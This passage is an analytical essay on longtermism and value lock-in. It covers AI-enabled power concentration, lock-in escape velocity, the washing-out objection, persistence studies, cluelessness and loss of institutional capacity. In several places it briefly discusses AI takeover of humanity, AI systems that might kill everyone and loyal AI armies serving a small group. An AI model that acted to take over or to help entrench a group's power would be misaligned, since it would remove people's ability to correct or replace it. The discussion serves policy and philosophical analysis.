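Competition is another source of change, and it weakens as power becomes concentrated. A world dictator might still give up power or reconsider his values, but MacAskill thinks this is less likely than in an open society because nobody could make a dictator defend his opinions. He also thinks the people most likely to seize such power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. A commenter on *Here Are The Pathways* objected that concentrated power is not bad in itself if whoever holds it has good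 values, and that dispersed power can lead to catastrophe too. The post's author agreed. The objection is correct, but when power is concentrated, the outcome depends on one party's character, with nobody able to correct it.

AI could make it easier to seize power. Today anyone who attempts a coup needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals can defeat it. If AI systems did that work and obeyed a small group, fewer people would be able to refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that loyal AI armies and bureaucracies would let leaders hold on to power with a much smaller coalition. Power could also become concentrated without a coup. *Here Are The Pathways* describes companies that continue to profit after automation has left most people without an income from work.

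### Territory that is easier to defend than to take

A lasting order does not need a single ruler. If defence permanently required far fewer resources than attack, several powers could each keep what they held, and the first division of territory would determine almost everything afterwards.

Whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, concludes Rob Wiblin of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, drawing on an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge considers a war between two civilisations that each occupy a galaxy, 2.5 million light years apart. An attacker with lasers would see where its targets had been 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, so a defender whose settlements moved unpredictably would have little to fear from lasers. Projectiles could steer, but even at 90% of the speed of light they would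 give up to 250,000 years of warning, and the defender would only have to nudge them off course. An invasion fleet would have to brake, which would make it visible for thousands of years.

The argument applies only to advanced civilisations that have already dispersed. Humanity still lives on one planet with a predictable orbit, and a war near Earth might well favour the side that struck first, because satellites are hard to hide or fortify. The winner could then decide who settled the rest of space.

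MacAskill discusses several ways to allocate star systems. "Finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. A more principled scheme could still rest on mistaken principles. He thinks the decision could come soon after AI begins to accelerate technology, because sending small spacecraft throughout the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output. Later owners could trade or give away their holdings, but the first allocation would determine what they started with.

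### Lock-in escape velocity

None of these technologies has to exist when a regime takes power. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can make themselves secure for only ten years. They use those ten years to secure another twenty, those twenty to secure another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The thirty-year tyranny from the opening cases would be a regime that secured the first ten years and the next twenty, but failed to secure the forty after that.

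Whether a regime survives depends on how quickly its risks fall. The table shows its chance of survival under three assumptions about the danger it faces, if its first stage lasts 10 years and each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before.

| Chance that the regime falls | Survives 5 stages (310 years) | Survives 17 stages (1.3 million years) | Never falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every decade | 4% | Practically none | 0% |
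| 10% in every stage, however long | 59% | 17% | 0% |
| 10% in the first stage, then half as much in each later one | 82% | 81% | 81% |

Only the last regime has a chance of lasting forever. To avoid eventually losing power, rulers have to keep reducing the risk of losing it faster than they extend their time in power, and MacAskill assumes in his example that they can.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give three reasons why a gradual process would be easier than locking everything in at once. Rulers could spread the burden over time, wait for better technology, and put off deciding what to make permanent. But over decades in power, a government can make mistakes, fall out with its supporters and lose its founders' sense of purpose. The gradual approach works only if AI removes these ordinary causes of decay.

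If it does work, the point of no return could come long before permanent control is technically possible. MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to start such a process. He suggests the founders of the United States might turn out to have started one, if AI-enforced institutions based on their liberal ideas one day govern the world.

People need not be malicious to try to entrench their values or power. Power is useful for almost any purpose, and someone with decent values might think it reckless to leave society open to a fascist takeover a century later. Rapid technological change would add a more immediate motive, because leaders might want much greater stability to survive and keep their positions during their own lifetimes.

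### How much could be settled this century

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. The estimate is a judgement, and he gives no calculation that others could check.

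A standard identity helps to show how large a claim this is. If V is the value of the future and I is everything that people will know by 2100, then

Var(V) = E[Var(V | I)] + Var(E[V | I]).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that will probably remain in 2100. The second reflects how far this century's events will have moved expectations, and MacAskill's estimate implies that it makes up about a third of the total. Suppose that the future will be worth either 1 or 0, with even chances today, and that this century is equally likely to improve or worsen the odds. If uncertainty fell by a third, the chance of the good future would be either 79% or 21% by 2100. If causes other than extinction and AI takeover produced only half of that fall, they would still move the chance to about 70% or 30% on their own.

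Even if the estimate is right, it does not show how much anyone can influence the result. Variance would also fall if humanity settled on excellent values after long and open debate.

The estimate depends heavily on when AGI arrives, and forecasts differ. In August 2025 MacAskill cited Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, for a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100. By July 2026 the site's forecasters expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists, published later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected it in 2050 if so. Part of the gap is due to the institute's definition of AGI, which requires an AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile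 in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

All these dates fall within this century, so the disagreement affects how long governments have to prepare more than whether MacAskill's mechanisms could appear before 2100. But AGI alone would not be enough, and Finnveden and his co-authors say that AI with the right stabilising features might take longer to develop. MacAskill also expects explosive technological progress. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a Forethought summary, he gave a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, would begin within ten years.

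### Could a fixed goal stay fixed?

Storing a goal perfectly does not keep it stable if the meaning of its terms changes. An AGI has to learn about the world to act in it, and what it learns may alter the concepts its goal refers to. Suppose a constitution gives every citizen one vote, and people later become able to copy their minds. The founders did not specify whether each copy may vote, so even perfectly loyal interpreters could disagree.

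Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest addressing this difficulty by starting up several copies of the original AGI, presenting the facts to each in a different order, and having them discuss the answer. If the copies still disagreed, the institution could choose an option that was safe but not ideal, and avoid the question from then on. In the extreme, it could stop all philosophical and technological progress.

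Consulting many copies helps only if they make different mistakes. The calculation with eleven copies assumed independent errors. If there is a 1% chance that a misleading argument will fool every copy in the same way, consulting a thousand copies still leaves a 1% risk. Banning new arguments would reduce that danger, but a civilisation that gave up technology too early might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that making an AI maximise a single fixed goal, and excluding every line of thought that does not directly serve it, would leave the AI less creative and adaptive, and so worse at achieving that goal. This is a good reason to expect a rigid institution to lose to a flexible competitor, but a weaker reason to expect it to fail without competition.

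Drift would not necessarily help humanity, either. An AGI whose idea of "citizen" had gradually changed might stop enforcing the founders' values but still not let anyone else choose.

Game theory offers another objection. A guard who always patrols on the same timetable is easy to avoid, so a rational guard varies the route at random. If rational agents sometimes have to randomise, nobody can predict everything they do from their goals. But choosing a route by rolling dice doesn't make the guard any less loyal. Randomness would affect the long-run future more directly if an institution chose randomly between outcomes it ranked equally, such as which of two groups should settle a galaxy. The outcome would be undecided until the draw and could be permanent afterwards.

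Random patrols also miss some intruders. If an institution had even a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a breach it could not repair, it would have practically no chance of lasting a million years. Its survival would depend on recovering from breaches, which is one purpose of the stored copies.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a reply to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that immortality produces neither stable values nor a takeover. Cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software can last indefinitely, but in practice it "consistently rots". A world of competing immortals is also easy to imagine. Hanson thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios comes close to producing permanent rule, the one in which a single AI rapidly outstrips the rest of the world, and he doubts that this will happen. He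 adds that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

The point about aliens makes little difference, because a billion years is still a thousand times as long as the million-year future in the opening cases. The point about takeover is more serious. Finnveden and his co-authors begin with an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, so their argument cannot show that one will arise. MacAskill replies that growth during an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive one. He also describes ways the future could become fixed without a single winner, such as through AI-enforced treaties and defensible territory in space.

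Domestic rivals might be easier to handle. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider assigning one AI system to watch each person. In 2022 they estimated that renting hardware with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. That is almost $88,000 a year for each person, several times the world's average income. But they report that the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At the slowest rate, the annual cost would fall to about $2,400 in two decades, and at the fastest, it would fall to about $290 in one. They doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch everyone so closely.

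However, values might become fixed even if competition continues. Hanson distinguishes takeover from a slower process in which competition in a stable universe eventually makes the "fittest" values the most common. Nobody would have chosen those values, and people might have no more power to change them than under a dictator.

### Lock-ins that most people would welcome

A permanent worldwide ban on slavery would count as lock-in because it would greatly reduce the range of possible futures, but few people would object to it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people might reasonably want to secure basic human rights for a very long time, and add that some stability may be needed to prevent bad values from becoming permanent later. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox" because humanity may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to avoid locking in far more.

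Hanson is wary of this reasoning. MacAskill hopes for a "long reflection", a safe period, perhaps of many centuries, in which people could debate what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. Hanson fears that any power strong enough to protect such a debate and limit competition between countries could become a permanent ruler. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than through competition. The danger is smaller if many independent states enforce a narrow ban than if a single authority has a general mandate.

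A ban on slavery and a compulsory world religion also differ in how they affect later choices. Slavery takes control away from enslaved people, so banning it protects far more choice than it removes. A compulsory religion would restrict everyone's judgement, including their judgement of the religion itself. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that a good institution might resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes and moral reflection.

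Even a welcome lock-in can be badly worded. A permanent ban on slavery that protected only human beings might exclude most of the world's slaves if it later turned out that artificial minds could suffer. If the ban left its scope open, a later majority could narrow it. Its drafters could allow amendments that extended protection but none that withdrew it. That would suit a ban on slavery, but a similar rule for voting rights could be disastrous, because someone who made a billion copies of his own mind might win them a billion votes that nobody could ever take away.

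## Whether lesser changes last, and whether their effects can be foreseen

People may never develop a way to make a set of values or a distribution of power permanent. If they don't, the long-term case for preventing lesser losses of control faces what critics call the washing-out objection. Extinction is permanent, but tyrannies fall, moral codes change, and after enough centuries the world may look much as it would have anyway. A government that wanted to help the distant future would then do better to focus on preventing extinction.

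Even if the washing-out objection fails and a lesser loss of control lasts for ages, people might have no long-term reason to prevent it, because they might not be able to tell whether it would make the distant future better or worse.

### How long a difference lasts

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney considers attempts to put the world into a better state and keep it there. An attempt's value depends on how much better that state is, how much more likely the attempt makes it, and how long it would last. It also depends on how long the world would otherwise have stayed in the worse state. If a country adopts a bill of rights in 1900 that it would have adopted in 1920 anyway, its reformers have gained twenty years of the bill's protections, however long the bill survives.

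Tarsney says that a difference ends with a "nullifying event", after which it no longer matters which state the world started in. Suppose a government prevents a worldwide dictatorship. Another dictator might take over a century later and cancel the benefit. Or a revolution might have overthrown the dictatorship by then, so that the world would have been free in any case. If humanity stays on Earth and every year has the same value, the expected value of the attempt is

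p × v × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt.

Here p is the increase in the probability of the better state, v is how much better each year is in that state, and T is the time when the Earth becomes uninhabitable. The rate r is the expected number of nullifying events per year, so e^(−rt) is the probability that none has happened by year t.

Suppose the effect of a lesser change has a 1% chance of ending in each century, and civilisation lasts 10,000 centuries of equal value. On average the effect lasts 100 centuries, or 1% of the future. If it lowers the value of each of those centuries by 5%, it lowers the total value of the future by about 0.05%, compared with 5% if it were permanent.

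| Chance per century that the difference ends | Expected duration | Share of a million-year future | Total cost of a 5% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 years | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 1% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 years | 10% | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 632,000 years | 63% | 3.2% |
| None | 1,000,000 years | 100% | 5% |

If there is also a 1% chance per century that the same loss would have happened later anyway, the difference lasts only about 50 centuries, and the figure in the second row halves.

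Nobody knows the true rate, and averaging over the plausible rates gives a different answer from using the most likely one. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the rate is 1% per century and a 5% chance that nothing will ever end the loss. The loss then lasts for almost 6% of the future on average, and the expected reduction in total value rises from 0.05% to 0.3%. Most of that reduction comes from the small chance that the loss is permanent. If that chance were one in a million, it would add practically nothing. The case for guarding against lesser losses for the sake of the distant future therefore depends largely on there being at least about a 1% chance that they are permanent.

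In his own example, which is about extinction, Tarsney compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risk with spending it on public health, which would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. He assumes, very cautiously, that the money would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by only 2 in 100 trillion. If humanity eventually settles other stars, reducing risk is better if nullifying events happen less than once in about 7,400 years. If humanity stays on Earth, they must happen less than once in about 83 million years. With more generous assumptions about what the money can achieve and how much value the Solar System will hold, the Earth-only threshold becomes once in about 170 years.

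The thresholds differ so much because a civilisation that spreads through space has more to gain or lose the longer it lasts. In that version of the model, the intervention is 10,000 times as valuable if nullifying events happen once every 100,000 years rather than once every 10,000. Tarsney therefore expects reducing existential risk to do more good than reforming institutions or changing values. He thinks reforms are easier to undo, and easier to achieve later if they fail now. He offers this as an intuition and does not estimate how often reforms would be nullified.

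Tarsney also tests how much the result depends on improbable assumptions. A one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles space, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that nullifying events then happen no more than once in a million years, are enough to make risk reduction about 47 times as valuable as public health. But the decision then depends on a one-in-a-million possibility, and he thinks it reasonable to distrust expected value at such odds. The figures for lesser losses depend on much larger probabilities, at least for people who take lock-in seriously.

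### When civilisation itself may not last

Civilisation may not have 10,000 centuries ahead of it. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows how much this matters, using a simple model that he takes from Ord. If each century is worth v and humanity has the same chance h of going extinct in every century, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − h)/h.

If the risk of existential catastrophe is 20% per century, close to some longtermists' estimates for this century, humanity can expect only four more centuries' worth of value, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

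Thorstad uses the formula to question the value of preventing extinction, but it applies equally to lasting improvements. If the risk is 20% per century, the loss from an order that makes every later century 5% worse is only a fifth of a century's value. If the risk is 0.1%, the loss is about fifty centuries' value.

High extinction risk also makes washing out less important. If the risk is 20% per century, a difference that would last until extinction lasts four centuries on average, and one that also has a 1% chance per century of fading lasts 3.8, because humanity would probably go extinct before the difference faded. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the averages are 999 and 90 centuries. So someone who thinks extinction is very likely cannot give washing out as the main reason to neglect lesser losses.

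The formula also does not favour preventing extinction over preventing lesser losses. At a 20% risk, lowering this century's extinction risk by five percentage points is worth a quarter of a century's value, while preventing the permanent 5% loss is worth a fifth. Both become less valuable as background risk rises, which makes goals such as reducing poverty today relatively more valuable.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, recalculates a published estimate to show how much background risk matters. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of human extinction from biological threats by 1%. In one of their models, each year of life saved would cost between $18 and $50. When Thorstad adds a background risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. He puts the cost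 of saving a year of life through the best global health charities at about $100.

He also criticises people who confuse the risk in one period with the risk over all time, a mistake that is just as easy to make about tyranny. Suppose there is a 2% chance in each century that somebody will establish a permanent world dictatorship. A generation that stops one delays dictatorship by about fifty centuries on average, rather than preventing it forever, because the next generation faces the same danger.

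All this assumes the risk of extinction stays constant, but it may be high now and fall later. If it stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.01%, Thorstad calculates that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century. He doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will reduce the risk so far and so soon. He leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the danger by putting civilisation under a single power that can manage the risk. But such a power could also make its own rule permanent. A lesser loss of control may therefore be least likely to fade in the very long futures where it would do the most harm.

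### What the historical record can show

Economists have tried to measure how long the effects of past institutions last. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Melissa Dell (2010) studied a system of forced labour that the Spanish ran from 1573 to 1812. It required more than 200 communities in what are now Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver and mercury mines. Dell compared districts just inside the area subject to the system with districts just outside it. Almost two centuries after the system ended, households inside consumed about 25% less, and the share of children with stunted growth was about six percentage points higher. She attributes part of the gap to large landowners outside the area, who helped to secure roads and other public goods there.

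In *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2008), Nathan Nunn used shipping records and documents listing enslaved people's ethnic origins to estimate how many people slave traders took from each African country between 1400 and 1900. The countries that lost the most people relative to their land area were generally the poorest in 2000. A country one standard deviation lower on this measure of losses had an income about 50% higher. Poverty before the trades is an unlikely explanation, because Nunn found that traders took more people from the more densely populated and prosperous areas.

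Morgan Kelly (2019) challenged this kind of research in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. Places near each other tend to be alike in climate, wealth and much else, so fifty neighbouring districts do not provide fifty independent pieces of evidence. Statistical tests that ignore this can make chance patterns look like firm results. Kelly took 27 persistence studies from leading journals and replaced their historical variables with random noise, generated so that nearby places had similar values. In many of them, the noise explained modern outcomes at least as well as the real variables had. This is a reason to distrust the precision of such studies, though it does not prove that forced labour or slave trading left no lasting harm. Dell's comparison across a boundary guards better against broad regional patterns than a comparison of whole countries does.

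Even if every estimate were right, two centuries would be too short a test. A difference with a 1% chance per century of ending has a 98% chance of surviving two centuries, and one with a 10% chance per century of ending still has an 81% chance. Survival is therefore only weak evidence for the lower rate, although the expected harm from a loss over a million years is about ten times as large at that rate. Researchers are also more likely to study and publish effects that lasted than effects that disappeared.

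Records of autocracies show more clearly how quickly particular governments fall. In *What Do We Know about Democratization after Twenty Years?* (1999), Barbara Geddes found that military regimes had lasted about nine years on average since 1946, regimes built around one person about fifteen, and single-party regimes about twenty-three. If regimes fell at a constant rate, a single-party regime would have about a 1% chance of lasting a century.

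But when an autocratic regime falls, another autocracy often replaces it. Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz later compiled data on 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, and about half of the transitions led to another autocracy. At that rate, a country would go through two such regimes on average before becoming a democracy. Forms of government can last much longer. Emperors ruled China, with interruptions, for more than two thousand years, even though many dynasties fell. So how long a loss of control lasts may depend on whether we judge it by who rules or by whether the people have any say.

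Destruction may have more lasting effects than construction. Between 1209 and 1229, a crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a dissenting Christian sect in southern France. MacAskill notes in his Forethought essay that Catharism had vanished from Europe by 1350. He uses the case to show how often people try to entrench their beliefs, but it also shows that an option can disappear for centuries without advanced technology. Nobody can say whether Europe is better or worse today because the Cathars lost, so the case is much stronger evidence that changes can last than that their effects can be foreseen.

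### Whether the future will resemble the past

MacAskill's main reply to the washing-out objection is that constant change in the past does not imply constant change in the future. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always settles into one slot. He thinks the technologies described in the previous section could remove the main causes of past change.

His book *What We Owe the Future* compares society to molten glass, which can take many shapes now but will later harden. One of his examples is the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period of intense philosophical debate in ancient China long before Confucian ideas became dominant. He thinks the whole world is now in a similar period.

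In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Schliesser (2022) criticizes this pattern of early plasticity and later rigidity. He points out that MacAskill gives no measure of how plastic a society is, and that MacAskill elsewhere describes the modern world as having a "single global culture". The age of the Hundred Schools was also the Warring States period, and Schliesser thinks the absence of an empire helped so many philosophies to flourish. He complains that MacAskill says too little about the institutions that sustain variety. Technology need not make values uniform. Writing allowed some ideas to survive for thousands of years, but it also greatly increased the number of ideas in circulation.

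The lack of a measure is a serious problem for anyone who claims that this century is uniquely important, because nobody can tell whether reformers have more influence now than they will have in 2200. It is less of a problem for the argument for guarding against lesser losses of control, which requires only that some future arrangement might be hard to reverse. And if institutions preserve variety, as Schliesser suggests, governments have a reason to protect them.

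Schliesser also objects that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman rely on most of the great powers agreeing to create a permanent institution, which he thinks would take something close to world peace. This is a good reason to think that route unlikely, but, as the previous section noted, rapid growth could make a single country dominant without anyone's agreement. A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better...?*, a LessWrong post about alternatives to reducing extinction risk, doubted that even technology could make values last. The commenter expected the ability to redesign minds to work like faster evolution, so that people who fixed their values would lose to people who could still change. Like the earlier argument about rigid institutions, this applies only where there is competition.

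### The objection also weakens the case against extinction

Anyone who accepts the washing-out objection has less reason to prevent an AI takeover, since the AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own. MacAskill argues that the objection weakens the case for preventing human extinction too.

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that someone who believes only the end of civilisation has lasting effects should try to maximise the chance that a civilisation originating with humans survives. AI systems could satisfy that aim even after killing everyone, so work to keep them under human control would lose its long-term justification, although it is the highest priority on Ord's list of existential risks. People who keep that priority are already judging some surviving civilisations to be better than others, so they would find it much harder to rule out a similar judgement about a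 world under permanent dictatorship.

Human extinction might not leave the Earth without a civilisation for ever, either. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that, if most other mammals survived, another species would eventually develop technology and rebuild civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances are 50%, the chance that nobody replaces humanity is 25%. If the replacements would be as good as humans on average, preventing extinction is then worth about 75% less than if nobody could replace us. A permanent 5% loss of the future's value would be a fifth as bad as extinction, rather than a twentieth.

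The possibility that another civilisation would replace ours makes a large difference only if the future lasts for hundreds of millions of years. Tarsney assumes that replacements would appear no more often than once in a million years, so humanity's absence would last at least a million years on average. In a million-year future like the one in the opening cases, much of the loss would occur before a replacement appeared. MacAskill's odds are also guesses, since nobody has seen intelligence evolve a second time. But anyone who argues that extinction matters overwhelmingly because the future is so long can't ignore what else might evolve in that time.

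### Telling better from worse

Tarsney says people might be unable to improve the far future either because they lack the power to make a lasting difference or because they don't know how to use the power they have. He thinks ignorance is the more plausible obstacle, because someone who knew the exact chances of every outcome could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders and include enough scientific discoveries and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it.

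Real forecasters fall far short of this. In Philip Tetlock's research, political experts became less accurate the further ahead they forecast, and at about five years they were only somewhat better than chance. Tarsney knows of no data set that tests forecasts more than a century ahead. Predicting the direction of an effect is easier than predicting events, but in a complicated society even the direction can be uncertain.

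In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves separates a harmless version of this problem from a serious one. The earlier case of helping a stranger across the road is the harmless version, because we have no more reason to expect a tyranny from helping than from refusing. She thinks it reasonable to let the two possibilities cancel out. The serious version, which she calls complex cluelessness, arises when there are real arguments on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, distributing mosquito nets saves children's lives but also affects population growth, and people can argue at length about whether that effect helps or harms later generations.

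In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen suggests considering every probability the evidence allows when it does not support one exact figure. Under a rule he discusses, an option is wrong only if some alternative is better in expectation on all of those probabilities. Suppose a policy will make the far future either better or worse by the same amount. If the reasonable probabilities that it helps run from 40% to 60%, the rule permits both adopting and rejecting it. If they run from 55% to 70%, rejecting it would be wrong, other things being equal. Mogensen argues that, judged by long-run effects, even giving to an effective malaria charity may not be clearly better than giving to one that grants wishes to sick children.

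It may be easier to predict whether a loss of control would be good or bad than to predict this for a change in values. People can't know that a lasting shift in religion or economic doctrine would improve the world unless they know which doctrine is better, and later generations may discover that they were wrong. They can expect a loss of control to be harmful if they just think future people are more likely to choose well than badly. In the earlier example with ten possible futures, if humanity has a 20% chance of finding the best, a 10% chance of choosing the worst, and otherwise gets one at random, the expected value is 0.54, compared with 0.5 if nobody chooses at all. If the two chances are reversed, it falls to 0.46. Whether losing control is harmful on average therefore depends on a single judgement about humanity, which a pessimist can dispute.

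That judgement does not settle every case. After the Second World War, the American occupation took control away from the Japanese government and drafted a new constitution, and Japan has been a democracy ever since. This temporary loss of national control gave ordinary Japanese people more control than before. Preventing a loss can also have side effects, and it is much harder to predict whether these will be good or bad. A country that builds up its army to resist a would-be world ruler might make both war and a military coup at home more likely. The judgement is most reliable for a takeover by a few people who remove every means of replacing them, because nobody could then correct bad results.

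If people can foresee whether such losses will make the future better or worse, but can't foresee this for most changes in values, governments have long-term reasons to protect elections, opposition and free debate, and much weaker ones to promote a particular doctrine. If they can foresee both, spreading better values might do as much good as protecting control, and governments would have no special reason to focus on control. If they can foresee neither, the long-term case against lesser losses fails. The case for preventing extinction would also be in doubt, because it requires confidence that humanity's future will be better than an empty world or whatever replaces us. Governments would then have to judge tyranny by its effects on the people who would live under it.

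## Loss of the capacity to govern

Humanity could lose control of its future without anyone seizing it if governments and other bodies lost the ability to notice problems, decide collectively, carry out decisions and correct errors. This ability, called institutional capacity, could disappear suddenly in a worldwide collapse or decay over decades. Institutions might also remain highly capable but gradually stop responding to people.

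### Noticing, deciding, acting and correcting

Suppose a chemical is slowly poisoning a country's rivers. Doctors, laboratories or journalists have to notice it, a legislature has to decide what to ban, and inspectors have to enforce the ban. If the legislature bans the wrong chemical, somebody has to discover the mistake and get the law changed, perhaps through the courts or the next election.

A failure in one of these abilities weakens the others. A government that censors newspapers to avoid embarrassment also loses a source of information about its rivers. One that can't collect taxes has to close laboratories and dismiss inspectors. When a legislature is deadlocked, officials have little reason to look for problems that nobody will fix. If a government never corrects its mistakes, people may stop complying even with its good decisions.

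Suppose a government has an 80% chance of noticing a problem, an 80% chance of then deciding well, and an 80% chance of carrying out its decision. Its first attempt succeeds 51% of the time. If it also has an 80% chance of recognising each failure and trying again, it eventually succeeds 84% of the time. If its chance of noticing problems halves and nothing else changes, eventual success falls to 63%. But governments rely on much the same laboratories and newspapers to notice problems and to recognise failed policies. If the chance of recognising a failure and trying again also halves, eventual success falls to 36%.

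Having many separate institutions helps preserve the capacity to govern, because they don't all make the same mistakes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a paper on what it means to control a system, points out that several bodies can lose control at once, and that this is less likely when systems consist largely of humans. If every city's inspectors relied on copies of one AI system, they would probably all miss a chemical that one copy missed.

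### Three layers of defence

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, provide a way to judge how dangerous such failures are. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does. Humanity goes extinct only if all three fail, so the probability of extinction is

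P(starts) × P(becomes global, if it starts) × P(kills everyone, if global).

If each of the three probabilities is one in ten, the risk is one in a thousand. Doubling one of them doubles the risk, but doubling all three makes it eight times as large. Weak institutions are dangerous because they can raise all three at once. The same governments often have to prevent disasters, respond to them and prepare for the worst.

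The model is about extinction, but it also helps to classify losses of capacity. A loss is temporary if people can restore the damaged layers. Until they do, the loss is a step towards existential catastrophe, because further disasters are more likely to get through.

### Would a collapse kill everyone?

After a worldwide collapse, prevention and response have failed, and only resilience is left. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez (2020) assesses whether that resilience would be enough to keep humanity from dying out within about a generation. She defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, water, power, transport and effective government, for more than six months.

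| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe climate change such as a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

In the mildest case she doubts that civilisation would collapse, though some of the people she cites think it would. In all three cases, she expects survivors to live on leftover supplies while they learn to feed themselves. Many would already know how, because probably one to two billion people are subsistence farmers. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. A population of 100 to 1,000 might be enough to repopulate the Earth.

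Rodriguez is optimistic mainly because survivors would live in many scattered groups. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is only about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same odds, that chance rises to 45%, but she finds it implausible that such large groups would face such poor odds.

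The calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent. She acknowledges that correlation would raise the risk, since an epidemic or a long winter might kill every group at once. She also worries that groups might avoid each other for fear of infection and become too small to last. Her research was preliminary, and for the section on surviving without food, water and power systems, she spent five to ten hours on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews with experts. She also set aside the possibility of a second catastrophe, or of centuries of stagnation that end in extinction.

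### Would survivors rebuild?

After a global collapse, humanity might go thousands of years without recovering industrial civilisation. Haydn Belfield's chapter in the collection *How Worlds Collapse* (2023) brings recovery and existential risk into the study of past collapses. Past collapses are an imperfect guide to a global one. When Roman rule ended in western Europe, literate states survived elsewhere and people could later learn from them, but no such states would remain after a global collapse.

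There are some reasons to think civilisation could recover. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, so it probably did not depend on one lucky accident. Survivors would also have books, domesticated crops and refined metal from ruined cities. Industrialisation began only once, so it is less certain that survivors could repeat it. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill worries that people are using up the easily reached coal that survivors would need to industrialise again. They could turn to charcoal and water power, but these might not support industry on the same scale. Living in scattered groups protects humanity from extinction but could also slow recovery, because small, isolated groups cannot support many specialists.

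A slow recovery would matter little in itself, since even five thousand years is only 0.5% of a million-year future. The values of the rebuilt civilisation could matter far more. The abolition of slavery and the right of all adults to vote came late in history, and might not come again. Years of fighting over food could leave people used to military rule and hostile to outsiders. But survivors might also learn from the disaster. In another chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*, Luke Kemp argues that inequality and extractive hierarchies make societies fragile. If he is right, survivors might do better than we have if they built more equal societies, but might collapse again if they copied the old hierarchies.

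In the opening case, survivors have a four in five chance of rebuilding. If the rebuilt civilisation is permanently 10% worse than the old one, the expected loss rises from 20% to 28%. A collapse could therefore be a temporary loss of control, a permanent but partial one, or, if nobody ever rebuilt, an existential catastrophe. Until survivors rebuilt, the risk of extinction would also be higher, because without governments they could do little to prevent or contain another disaster.

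### Slow political decay

Governments can also lose some of their capacity while remaining in place. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg measures democracy worldwide with the help of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. Its latest figures appear in *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which calls a country "autocratizing" when its level of democracy is falling substantially.

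| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries becoming more autocratic | 12 | 44 |
| Countries becoming more democratic | 27 | 18 |
| Share of people in countries becoming more autocratic | 9% | 41% |
| Share of people in autocracies | 50% | 74% |
| Share of people in liberal democracies | 17% | 7% |

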